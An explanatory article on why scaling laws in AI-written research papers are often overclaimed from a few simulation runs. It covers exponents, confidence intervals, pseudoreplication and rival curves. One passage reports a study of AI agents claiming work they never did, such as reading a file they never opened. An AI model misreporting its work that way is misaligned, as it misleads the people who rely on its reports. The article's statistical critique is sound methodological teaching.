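# Overclaimed scaling laws in AI-generated research: what a few simulation runs can and cannot show

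## From a fitted line to a claimed law

A scaling law is a claim that one quantity changes with size by a fixed formula over a wide range. Size can mean the population of a city, the mass of an animal, the number of parameters in a language model, or the number of AI agents working on a job. Machine learning researchers rely heavily on these laws because a trend across small models helps them decide whether a large one is worth paying for.

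AI systems now write research papers, from the question to the finished manuscript. They can easily produce one by running a simulation at a few sizes, fitting a line to the results and claiming a scaling law. The trend may be real, and the law may even be true, but a handful of runs can rarely show that it is. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI-written papers make this mistake, so the evidence on how common it is remains indirect.

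### Power laws and exponents

Most scaling laws are power laws of the form y = a·x^β, where x is the size, y is the quantity of interest, the constant a sets the overall level, and β is the exponent. Multiplying the size by λ multiplies y by λ^β (Altmann 2024, *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*). If β is 1, the relation is linear, and doubling the size doubles y. The relation is super-linear if β is above 1 and sub-linear if it is below 1. In cities, a standard example, researchers have claimed exponents of about 1.15 for economic output and patents, and about 0.85 for infrastructure such as roads. Doubling a city's population would then multiply its patents by 2.2 but its roads by only 1.8.

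The formula is stricter than it looks. The growth factor depends only on the ratio of the two sizes, so going from 10 to 20 agents must have the same effect as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Plenty of things outgrow their size for a while without obeying that. ("Near-linear" just means an exponent close to 1, and the phrase is empty until the writer says how close, and with what uncertainty.)

### Four runs and a line

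In an invented example, an AI system simulates teams of software agents working through a pool of tasks, with one run at each of four team sizes. An unfinished task counts as a fraction of a task.

| Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks per agent | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 25.1 | 1.26 | 21.7 |
| 40 | 41.0 | 1.03 | 47.3 |
| 80 | 107.7 | 1.35 | 102.8 |

The system then writes a paper, and the abstract announces "a novel super-linear scaling law" with exponent 1.12.

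Each row is one run, a complete execution of the simulation at one setting. Simulations like this make random choices, such as which agent picks up which task and how long the task takes, and a number called the seed determines them. Repeating a setting with the same seed reproduces the same result, so an independent run needs a different seed. Each run therefore counts as one observation, and the example has four. A run with 80 agents is one observation of what 80 agents do, even if it writes a million entries to its log file.

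To get the exponent, take logarithms of both sides of the power law: log y = log a + β·log x. That is the equation of a straight line with slope β, which is why a power law looks straight when both axes are logarithmic. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Since each team here is twice the size of the one before, the sum is short enough to do by hand. In base-2 logarithms the slope is

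β = [3·log₂(107.7/9.5) + log₂(41.0/25.1)] / 10 = (3 × 3.503 + 0.708) / 10 = 1.12.

The smallest and largest teams have the most influence in that formula. The full fitted curve is y = 0.754·x^1.12, and the last column of the table gives its values.

The usual measure of how well the line fits is R², the share of variation in the data that the line accounts for. In natural logarithms, the squared distances of the four results from their average add up to 3.07, and their squared distances from the line add up to 0.046. So R² = 1 − 0.046/3.07 = 0.985, and the paper can truthfully report that a power law accounts for 98.5% of the variation in log output.

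That R² is weaker evidence than it seems. Output rose elevenfold from the smallest team to the largest, and almost any rising line would account for most of a rise that big. Altmann warns that R² is often high even where the data visibly bend, provided y varies enough. In Altmann's city data, changing the minimum population that counts as a city moved the estimated exponents by about 0.2, while R² typically stayed very high. A drop of 0.2 would take the exponent here from 1.12 to 0.92, which would make the scaling sub-linear instead of super-linear.

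A confidence interval shows more directly how uncertain the exponent is. It is the range of exponents compatible with the data at a stated level, here 95%. If the experiment were repeated many times and the interval computed each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Scatter widens the interval, while more independent runs and a broader spread of sizes narrow it. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) estimates an exponent of 1.11, give or take 0.03, for the economic output of US cities, using data on several hundred cities. The invented exponent of 1.12 is almost the same, but its interval runs from roughly 0.70 to 1.54.

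Even a narrow interval is valid only if the data come from a power law with the kind of scatter that the method assumes. Otherwise, as Leitão and colleagues point out, an interval that excludes 1 does not establish a non-linear law, because the linear and non-linear versions may both be wrong. For the US output data, their test rejected all five models they tried, even though the error bar was small.

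### How an AI system gets from a question to a paper

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs code, analyses the output and drafts the paper. (Some authors set the bar lower. For Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a system built on a language model qualifies if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage.)

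*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers that carries out every step from idea to written paper. A person names a subfield, and the system proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a literature database and drops ideas that resemble existing work too closely. It then writes and runs the code, plots the results and keeps notes in the style of a lab journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, and a separate AI reviewer scores the paper.

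One version of that system plans at most five experiments per idea, with a two-hour limit on each. A scaling study with a single run at each of four sizes would fit within those limits. The more open-ended version can repeat an experiment with different seeds and report the mean and standard deviation, so it could run each size more than once if the agent used part of its budget on repeats.

Producing a paper with AI no longer requires a purpose-built system. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an off-the-shelf coding agent instructions and 12 hours to produce a draft, with at most two experiments at a time and 30 minutes for each. All the local computation ran on a laptop. Five consecutive attempts ended in a finished paper, with no research advice from a human. Other set-ups give the agent more to start from. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues,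 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work. The agent must then submit a new paper with its code and execution logs.

A reader could find the seeds and the runs left out of the paper in those logs, but the logs are often missing. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

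Human authors also make claims about how AI teams scale, as the invented paper does. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a two-parameter scaling law for how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and uses a small pilot to estimate the parameters. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) studies how communication and code output scale in organisations of up to nine agents. The developers of ASI-ARCH, an AI system that searches for new neural-network designs, announced a scaling law for scientific discovery itself.

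### The argument inside the abstract

The invented paper does not state the argument that leads from the four runs to "a novel super-linear scaling law". That argument has seven premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The line fits closely.* The R² of 0.985 shows this. It is the only premise that the four runs settle by themselves.
2. *So the exponent is known.* This takes a confidence interval, and enough independent runs to make it narrow. For a super-linear claim the whole interval has to lie above 1.
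3. *So the relation is a power law.* Someone has to fit other simple curves to the same data and show that they do worse, over a wide range of sizes. A rule of thumb that Altmann reports asks for a straight line over more than two orders of magnitude, which is a hundredfold range. From 10 to 80 agents is eightfold.
4. *So size causes the growth.* The number of agents must change while everything else stays put. If the larger teams also had more computing time, or a longer list of tasks to draw on, either could produce the trend.
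5. *So nobody picked the result from many others.* Only a full record can show this: every run, every measure of success and every fit that the agent tried, including the ones it dropped.
6. *So it holds at other sizes.* The evidence here is a set of correct predictions for sizes that played no part in the fit.
7. *So it is a new law.* This calls for a search of earlier work, and for some reason to think that the pattern reaches beyond one simulation.

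Each claim in that list gives little support to the next, despite the word "so". Even if a thousand seeds showed that the exponent was within 0.01 of 1.12, the trend could still come from the longer task list. Even a faultless design could produce a curve that flattens at 200 agents. The doubts also compound. If each of the last six premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

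The last premise requires more than authors tend to notice, because "law" has a specific meaning. Altmann reserves "statistical law" for a simple function with few parameters that researchers have proposed for many observations in different settings and that plays an important role in a theory or model. The invented power law is simple, but it describes one simulation, and no theory predicts it or depends on it. Altmann gives almost this case as a counterexample. A parametric model fitted to specific data, in isolation, implies nothing about general validity and gives no insight into where the pattern comes from. As for "novel", the AI Scientist runs up to ten rounds of literature queries per idea, while only 38% of the systems surveyed by Ding and colleagues reported any method for checking novelty.

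An overclaim is a statement stronger than the evidence reported for it, even if every number in it is real. Here, that means asserting one of the listed premises without the evidence it needs. The invented abstract does this several times in five words. "Super-linear" implies that the exponent is known to exceed 1. "Scaling" implies a power law, with size as its cause. "Law" implies that the pattern holds at sizes and in settings that nobody tried, and "novel" implies that a literature search found no earlier report of it. A sentence such as "in four single runs, output grew somewhat faster than the number of agents" would have needed none of these premises.

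Under this definition, a law can be overclaimed even if it turns out to be true. If somebody later ran fifty seeds at every size up to 10,000 agents and found 1.12 again, the original abstract would still have been an overclaim when it appeared. An overclaim also need not be dishonest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for cases where an agent reports work that its own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The agent in the invented example did not overclaim in that sense, since it ran all four simulations and reported them accurately. The definition here is closer to the standard in the *Paper Checklist Guidelines* of NeurIPS (2022), a leading machine learning conference, under which authors should match their claims to how far their results can be expected to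 generalise.

A paper can use a power law without overclaiming. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model how a population of AI agents might grow. They model the agents' combined work as a power law in the number of agents, but they label this relation an assumption and say their theory is not meant to make precise quantitative predictions about real populations.

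## How precisely a few runs fix the exponent

The invented paper's exponent of 1.12 has a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 1.54, so the four runs are compatible with clearly sub-linear, linear or strongly super-linear growth.

### The arithmetic of the interval

The standard error of an exponent is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if somebody repeated the whole experiment. For a line fitted by least squares it is

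SE(β) = s / √Σ(ln xᵢ − m)²

where the xᵢ are the team sizes, m is the average of their logarithms, and s is the typical distance of a run from the line. To get s, add up the squared distances, divide by n − 2 and take the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because a line can pass exactly through any two points, so two runs give no information about scatter. Four runs leave two independent pieces of information about it (two "degrees of freedom").

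In the invented data the squared distances add up to 0.0457, so s = √(0.0457/2) = 0.151, which means a typical run lies about 15% above or below the line. The logarithms of the four sizes lie 0.35 and 1.04 on either side of their average, and the square root in the formula is 1.55. The standard error is therefore 0.151/1.55 = 0.098.

With four runs, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way, so its half-width is 4.30 × 0.098 = 0.42. The multiplier would be about 1.96 with hundreds of runs. It is larger here because s is a rough estimate, and with two degrees of freedom the true scatter could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.95. Student's t distribution accounts for this uncertainty, and Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends it for samples smaller than about 30.

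Shortcuts in calculating the interval make the exponent look more precise than it is. If a paper reported "1.12 ± 0.10", with 0.10 as one standard error, a quick reader would conclude that the exponent exceeds 1. With four runs, an interval of that width contains the true value only 58% of the time. Using 1.96 as the multiplier widens the interval to 0.93 to 1.31, which does so 81% of the time.

The bootstrap doesn't help either. It resamples the runs with replacement, refits the line to each sample and keeps the middle 95% of the slopes. The resulting interval for the invented runs is 0.71 to 1.40, because no refitted line can be steeper than the steepest line through two of the original points. Krishnamachari warns that such intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight observations.

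With three runs, the multiplier rises to 12.7. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes a bootstrap from three points as "essentially degenerate", since three points almost fully constrain the line. Crawley and Tanaka compared their theory with OpenAI's published results on two benchmarks, which covered only three sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents). OpenAI's report didn't give the number of trials or any standard errors, so Crawley and Tanaka drew no error bars. They called their fits a consistency check, noted that many other curves would pass through the same points, and said that the results do not establish a scaling law.

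### Testing against the wrong number

Fitting software usually prints a p-value next to the slope. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from an assumed slope if that slope were the true one. The default assumed slope is zero, which would mean that team size makes no difference.

For the invented data, the estimate is 1.12/0.098 = 11.5 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.008. A research agent can truthfully report that the scaling exponent is "highly significant", but the test only supports the claim that bigger teams complete more tasks, which nobody doubted. The p-value also adds no evidence beyond the R² of 0.985, because with exactly four points it always equals 1 − √R².

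A claim of super-linear growth requires testing the exponent against 1. The estimate is 0.12/0.098, or about 1.2, standard errors from 1, and the p-value is about 0.34. If growth were exactly linear, about a third of such four-run experiments would produce an exponent at least this far from 1.

A p-value of 0.34 doesn't show that growth is linear, either. Krishnamachari sets out a separate standard for claiming that two things are the same, and a claim of "near-linear" scaling has to meet it. The researcher names a margin before the experiment, and the whole confidence interval has to fall inside that margin. For a margin of 0.95 to 1.05 and the scatter of the invented data, that would take about sixteen runs at each of the four sizes and an estimate almost exactly equal to 1.

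### More sizes or more runs

An author can narrow the interval by testing a wider range of sizes or by repeating runs at the sizes already tested. The table assumes the same scatter between runs as in the invented data, s = 0.151.

| Design | Runs | Agents simulated in total | Multiplier | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each at 10, 20, 40 and 80 | 4 | 150 | 4.30 | 0.098 | 0.42 |
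| One run each at eight sizes, doubling from 10 to 1,280 | 8 | 2,550 | 2.45 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| Five runs each at 10, 20, 40 and 80 | 20 | 750 | 2.10 | 0.044 | 0.09 |

If the estimate stayed at 1.12, either remedy would rule out linear growth. Much of the benefit in both cases comes from the multiplier, which falls quickly once there are more than a handful of runs.

The wider range works because noise matters less when the sizes are far apart. Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, shows this with a "local exponent", the slope of the line joining just two points on logarithmic axes:

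β_loc = β + ln(1 + η) / ln(x₂/x₁)

Here η is the relative error in the second measurement. If η is 15%, the exponent is off by 0.20 when the two team sizes differ by a factor of 2, by 0.07 when they differ by a factor of 8, and by 0.03 when they differ by a factor of 128. In British income data, Barthelemy found that the local exponents varied widely between cities of similar size but were within 0.1 of 1.0 for most pairs whose populations differed by a factor of 100 or more.

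The wider range needs fewer runs, but they are bigger ones. If cost rises with the number of agents, eight sizes cost more than three times as much as five repeats of the original four. Repeats also measure the noise directly at each size, whereas single runs leave an author to infer it from distances to a line that may be the wrong curve. (Putting all twenty runs at 10 and 80 would shrink the half-width to 0.07, but then nothing in between could reveal a bend.)

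People who fit scaling laws to trained models face the same choice. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that training several small models can sometimes give a better estimate than training one large one, because results vary between seeds. The 2026 study trains every model five times. For experiments in general, Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum and calls thirty comfortable.

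### What counts as one observation

Treating every agent or every time step as a separate observation narrows the interval with much less computing than new runs would take. Suppose the research agent splits each of its four log files into a hundred entries, and all the entries from a run lie equally far from the line. With 400 observations in the formula, the interval shrinks to between 1.11 and 1.14. This appears to rule out linear growth, although nobody has run another simulation.

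Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. The formula is valid only if the observations have independent errors, which tend to cancel as observations accumulate. But entries from one run share a seed and a history. If an early accident sends half the team after a hopeless task, it lowers the output of every agent at every later time step, and averaging over those entries doesn't remove the effect. The remedy, as Krishnamachari explains, is to reduce each run to a single number and do the statistics on those numbers.

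AI agents that talk to each other add a further source of dependence. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, started groups of eight agents from the same language model with the same settings, differing at most in a private briefing. Some groups discussed a budget for 30 rounds and others did not interact. All agents answered a short, unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Agents that had talked shifted their answers by about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, than agents with the same briefings that had not. A control group that wrote at similar length without partners also drifted, though less, so talking may not account for the whole shift.

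The more alike the agents in a run become, the more counting them separately overstates the sample size. If the correlation between them is ρ, m agents are equivalent to m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 in their four main sets of runs. In some sets, counting agents separately would have done no harm, but in the worst case it overstated the sample by a factor of 1.91, making eight agents equivalent to about four. The overstatement grows with team size. At a correlation of 0.129, a team of 80 would be equivalent to about seven independent agents, and no team, however large, would be equivalent to eight. It is safest to follow Zheng and colleagues' rule and count each interacting population as one replicate.

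Following that rule takes computing time, which researchers don't always have. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had networks of more than 600 AI agents play a repeated game in which each agent chose whether to cooperate. For most tests they could run only one simulation per condition, so they computed confidence intervals by resampling agents. These intervals capture differences between agents, as they state, but cannot show how much the result would change in a second simulation. Where they had several simulations, they resampled whole runs first and then agents within them, which they describe as giving more realistic uncertainty. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work of this kind, and uses 30 runs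 of a simulated online forum, each with a different seed.

Separate runs can depend on each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which studies how opinions converge among AI agents, reports 468 runs but uses only three seeds. Each seed fixes the agents' dispositions, their starting opinions and some of the networks that connect them, and many runs share all of these. The paper therefore presents its tests as evidence of consistency across its own grid of settings and does not generalise from them. Runs with different seeds can also be dependent, because some random-number generators produce related sequences from neighbouring seeds. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) advises against using the run number as the seed and suggests scrambling it first with a cryptographic hash.

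A reader also has to check what the seeds varied. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits each of its curves with 30 seeds, but these only change where the curve-fitting program starts its search, and the training results stay the same. The paper explains this clearly, but an AI system summarising it could easily misreport the 30 seeds as 30 experiments.

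Dependent observations can still improve an estimate. Choshen and colleagues found that adding intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training, made scaling-law estimates considerably more accurate. But the extra checkpoints don't add to the number of training runs.

### Noise that changes with size

Least squares on logarithmic axes also assumes that a 15% deviation is equally likely at every size, and authors rarely check this. If results vary much more for small teams than for large ones, the fit gives the small teams too much weight and the standard error can be wrong.

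There are good reasons to expect unequal noise. When a total is the sum of many independent contributions, its variance grows in proportion to its average, so the relative noise shrinks as the total grows. When random factors multiply, as they would if one coordinator's skill raised or lowered everybody's output, the relative noise stays the same. Leitão and colleagues cover both cases with one formula:

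variance of y = γ × (average of y)^δ

The sum has δ = 1 and the product has δ = 2. The usual method amounts to assuming δ = 2 and bell-shaped scatter in ln y.

They tested how much this matters on 15 data sets about cities in the UK, the US, the European Union, Brazil and the wider OECD. Each data set covered between 93 and 5,565 cities, and the quantities included income, patents, cinema visits and deaths from AIDS. They fitted five models to each data set, all with the same power law for the average. Two models had log-normal noise (bell-shaped in ln y), and two had noise that was bell-shaped in y itself. In each pair, one model fixed δ and the other estimated it from the data. The fifth model assigned each patent or dollar at random to a person, with odds that depended on the size of that person's city.

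To test for linear growth, they fitted every model twice, once with a free exponent and once with β fixed at 1. They compared the two fits by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

where L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of free parameters and N is the number of cities. A lower value is better, and the second term penalises the extra parameter. If freeing the exponent lowered the BIC by at least 6, they counted the scaling as non-linear. If it raised the BIC, they counted it as linear, and anything in between was inconclusive. Under the usual noise assumption, the four invented runs give a difference of 0.9, which is inconclusive.

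The conclusion often depended on the noise model. The table compares the usual method with the model with bell-shaped noise in y and δ = 1.

| Data set | Cities | Usual method (δ = 2) | Bell-shaped noise in y (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic output | 381 | 1.11, super-linear | 1.14, super-linear |
| US roads | 459 | 0.85, sub-linear | 0.82, sub-linear |
| UK income | 100 | 0.97, linear | 1.07, super-linear |
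| EU theatres | 398 | 0.91, linear | 1.47, super-linear |
| AIDS deaths in Brazil | 1,812 | 0.74, sub-linear | 1.13, super-linear |

In Leitão and colleagues' tabulated results, the verdict differed between models for nine of the 15 data sets and was the same across all five models for the other six. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because the model in the right-hand column was never the best for any data set. Leitão and colleagues based their own conclusions on a model that fitted adequately, if there was one, and otherwise required the best model with each kind of noise to agree. They counted four data sets as linear, four as super-linear, three as sub-linear and four as inconclusive. One inconclusive case was attendance at European cinemas, for which the usual method gave an exponent of 1.46 ± 0.19, while log-normal noise with a free δ fitted better and gave 1.00.

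The exponent changes because δ determines which cities have the most influence on the fit. The usual method gives a village the same weight as a metropolis, and there are far more villages. In Brazil, half the population lives in the largest 3.6% of municipalities. AIDS deaths grow sub-linearly with population among small Brazilian cities and roughly linearly among large ones, so each model's exponent depends on which cities it weights most.

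Even these tests may be too generous, because they assume that the cities are independent. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) argues that researchers have mostly ignored violations of that assumption when testing such laws.

Simulations have an advantage over cities here, because the experimenter can choose the sizes and repeat each one. Five runs at every size would show whether results vary more for small teams, which a single run at each size can't. If they do, a plot of the distances from the fitted line would show a wider spread at small sizes. Refitting the four invented runs with δ = 1 moves the exponent only from 1.12 to about 1.15, which is trivial compared with a half-width of 0.42. A shift of that size would start to matter with enough runs to bring the half-width below 0.1.

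The usual method also has to drop any run in which a team completed nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If that happens mostly to small teams, small teams look more productive than they are, and the fitted exponent comes out too low.

### When a few runs are enough

An obvious objection is that researchers can control everything in a simulation, unlike in a city, and that if the output hardly varies between seeds, repeating each run twenty times wastes computing power.

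That is correct when the noise really is small. For four runs at sizes from 10 to 80, the half-width is 2.8 × s. An estimate of 1.12 would exclude linear growth if s were below about 0.044, meaning that runs typically landed within 4% or so of the line. An exponent far from 1 can tolerate more noise. If the invented data had given an exponent of 2 with the same 15% scatter, the interval would have run from 1.58 to 2.42, and four runs would have been plenty to show super-linear growth. Barthelemy puts the conditions for trusting a simple fit in similar terms: enough orders of magnitude on both axes, not too much noise and, for a claim of non-linearity, an exponent clearly different from 1. By that standard even US economic output in 2010 was doubtful, with an exponent of 1.13 and an R² of 0.98, because a straight proportional line also fitted well. (Barthelemy does go on to class the US data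 used by Leitão and colleagues as clearly super-linear.)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* estimated parameters from teams of up to five agents, and those estimates correctly predicted the results for teams of thirty. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a narrow interval, because the interval depends on the assumptions used to calculate it.

An author has to show that the noise is small by repeating runs with different seeds. Running the 10-agent simulation ten more times would be a start and take little compute, although larger teams could behave differently. Repeats with the same seed produce identical output, which a careless research agent could mistake for proof that there is no noise.

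The defence also fails for the invented paper. The local exponent is 1.40 from 10 to 20 agents, 0.71 from 20 to 40, and 1.39 from 40 to 80. Either this variation is due to noise, in which case four runs are too few, or the three slopes are real and output doesn't follow a power law.

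## Whether the relation is a power law at all

More runs would narrow the interval around the invented exponent, but they would not show that a power law is the right curve. Least squares finds the best straight line through points on logarithmic axes, whatever curve they came from. That line will usually fit well over an eightfold range of team sizes.

### Why most curves look straight

Any smooth curve resembles a straight line over a short enough stretch, as *Speaking Truth to Power About Weblogs* (2004), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out. The same goes for curves on logarithmic axes, where the steepness at size x is

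β(x) = x · y′(x) / y(x)

and y′(x) is the slope on ordinary axes. For a power law, β(x) is the same at every size. For other curves it changes, often slowly. The curve y = x·ln x has β(x) = 1 + 1/ln x, which falls from 1.43 at 10 agents to 1.23 at 80. A power law with an exponent of 1.31 stays within 3% of that curve the whole way, whereas the invented runs typically missed their fitted line by 15%.

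The table gives the apparent exponents of four curves that contain no noise at all. None of them is a power law.

| Curve | 10 to 20 | 20 to 40 | 40 to 80 | 10 to 80 | R² of a fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·ln x | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 0.9995 |
| x − 5 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.993 |
| x + 20 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.985 |
| Amdahl's law, 99.9% parallel | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

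A power-law fit can suggest super-linear scaling or diminishing returns even when the relation is linear and each extra agent adds exactly one task. If five agents in every team of x only coordinated and the rest finished one task each, output would be x − 5, and a research agent that fitted a power law would report super-linear scaling. If every agent finished one task and a shared script completed another 20 regardless of team size, output would be x + 20, and the same fit would suggest steeply diminishing returns.

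A curve of this kind, y = 1.29·(x − 2.5), fits the four invented runs slightly better than the power law does, with the same number of fitted constants (two). Its squared errors, in natural logarithms, add up to 0.0445, against 0.0457 for the power law. The two curves differ by about 0.1 on the BIC, far short of the 6 that Leitão and colleagues required. But they imply different effects of team size. Under the power law, every increase in team size makes each agent more productive, without limit. Under the other curve, a team loses the equivalent of two or three agents to overhead, and after that each extra agent adds 1.29 tasks.

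A wider range of sizes makes it easier to tell a gently bending curve from a straight line, because the gap between them grows with the square of the range on the logarithmic axis. The same bend produces a gap about five times as large over a hundredfold range as over an eightfold one. This is the reasoning behind the rule of thumb Altmann reports, that the sizes should span more than two orders of magnitude.

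Repeating the runs can also reveal a bend, but it takes many repeats. Suppose output really followed x·ln x, with 15% scatter between runs. A common check adds a squared term, (ln x)², to the straight line and tests whether its coefficient differs from zero. An author would need about 87 runs at each of the four original sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the 5% level. With eight sizes from 10 to 1,280, about seven runs at each would be enough.

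### Curves with a ceiling

Amdahl's law, from 1967, describes how much faster a fixed job finishes when N processors share it. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, the speed-up is

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, with routine subtasks as the parallel part of the work.

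If 99.9% of the work is parallel, the speed-up cannot exceed 1,000. Ten agents finish the job 9.9 times as fast as one agent, and 80 finish it 74 times as fast. An author who measured only teams of 10 to 80 would get an exponent of 0.97 and could fairly call the scaling near-linear over that range. But 1,000 agents would achieve a speed-up of only 500, and adding another 9,000 would less than double that.

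Teams of AI agents can fall short of the speed-up that Amdahl's law predicts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed such teams on jobs that differed in how easily the agents could divide them. The speed-up was largest on the highly parallel jobs, but even there it stayed below Amdahl's limit. On the highly serial jobs, the teams gained almost nothing.

The ceiling applies to a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* offers Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, which fits better if bigger teams take on more work in the same time. Gustafson's law has no ceiling, but it is a straight line with a small offset, so it isn't a power law either. The invented simulation could follow either law, depending on whether large teams run short of tasks. The scaling law in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has two parameters, one of which captures a similar distinction.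 A value close to zero indicates a hard ceiling, and a positive value indicates continuing gains from extra agents.

### What a high R² can rule out

The best-known warning against trusting R² comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*. Their subject is a different kind of power law, which describes how often values of different sizes occur:

p(x) ∝ x^−α

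Comparing the number of cities that have ten thousand inhabitants with the number that have a million describes the distribution of a single variable, population. A scaling law relates two variables, such as a city's population and its economic output. In the invented simulation, a count of how many agents finished one, two or ten tasks would be a distribution, while a plot of total output against team size shows a relation.

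Their argument about R² applies to both. A large sample from a true power law rarely produces a low R², so a low value is good evidence against a power law. A high value is only weak evidence for one, because many other curves rarely produce a low R² either. In a 2004 post, Shalizi drew 10,000 random numbers from a log-normal distribution, which is not a power law, and kept the 5,112 that were at least 1. A straight line fitted to their cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes covered four orders of magnitude and had an R² of 0.962. With exact probabilities in place of the random sample, R² rose to 0.994. A good straight-line fit therefore doesn't establish a power law, even over a range well beyond two orders of magnitude.

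Clauset and colleagues rightly reject least squares for estimating the exponent of a distribution. On simulated data with a true exponent of 2.5, one common version of the method gave 1.5. Their objection does not carry over to a relation between two variables, where least squares converges on the right exponent as data accumulate, provided that the relation is a power law. A reviewer who cites Clauset and colleagues to reject a scaling study merely for using least squares has confused the two problems.

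Instead of using R², Clauset and colleagues first test whether the data lie further from the fitted power law than chance would explain, then compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal. They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had said followed power laws. According to Shalizi's later post, *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), the first test rejected the power law in seven cases, and the log-normal could be ruled out in only one. Only word frequencies received the top rating for statistical support.

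Passing the first test means little when the sample is small. Clauset and colleagues simulated data from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and with 100 or fewer observations the test typically could not reject the power law for any of them. A scaling study with four runs needs a different test because it concerns a relation rather than a distribution, but its small sample is an even bigger problem.

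### Totals and output per head

In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, Shalizi (2011) applied similar scepticism to a relation between two variables. Using data on 366 US metropolitan areas in 2006, he reproduced the familiar super-linear result for total economic output, with an exponent of 1.12 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15) and an R² of 0.96.

If a city's total output follows a power law in population with exponent 1.12, its output per person must follow one with exponent 0.12. The two statements are mathematically equivalent, but R² fell to 0.24 when Shalizi fitted output per person. The original fit was good mostly because cities with more people produce more. Even if output per person had been unrelated to population, a line through the totals would have had an R² of 0.94.

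The data on output per person also did not clearly favor a power law. A logarithmic curve had an R² of 0.23, and a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, had an R² of 0.26. Shalizi then simulated cities from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to their total output. The fits typically gave an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, with 95% of the exponents between 1.10 and 1.15. A power law fitted to total output would therefore give the same headline numbers even if output per person had a ceiling.

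The invented paper has the same weakness. Its R² drops from 0.985 to 0.44 if the research agent fits tasks per agent instead of total tasks. A line with a slope of 1, which would mean team size has no effect on productivity, accounts for 97.4% of the variation in the totals.

A narrow range on the vertical axis can also make it hard to tell a power law from another curve. Shalizi re-examined measurements of walking speeds in 15 cities, towns and villages, which ranged only from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second. The original researchers had fitted a logarithmic curve to the data, and later authors fitted a power law. Both seemed to fit well, although at most one can be right.

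### What local exponents add

Barthelemy addressed Shalizi's objection. If one power law holds throughout, the slope between a pair of cities, called the local exponent, should settle near a single value as the difference in their sizes grows. The 2010 figures for US economic output left Barthelemy in doubt, but in the 2013 data the local exponents for output per person settled near 0.11 and stayed above zero.

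Barthelemy also looked for the city whose local exponents with all the others varied least, and used it as a benchmark to predict the rest. With New York as the benchmark for total output, 98% of predictions were within a factor of two of the true figure. That standard is lenient, because assuming the same output per person in every city would nearly always meet it too. In Shalizi's data, that assumption gave a typical error of about 30%.

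The local exponents are better evidence, and they support the claim that output grows faster than population. Shalizi accepts a weak tendency of that kind. But the exponents do much less to show which curve is right, because Shalizi's logarithmic curve almost coincides with the power law over the range of the data and would produce much the same values.

In other datasets, the method revealed problems that a fitted exponent had hidden. For public libraries in European cities, the fit gave an exponent of 0.80, but the local exponents didn't converge to that value. The benchmark method gave 0.17 ± 0.32, and only 55% of its predictions came within a factor of two. For patents in cities across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 37% of predictions came within that range. Barthelemy doubted that any simple scaling form applied, possibly because the data mixed countries with very different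 economies.

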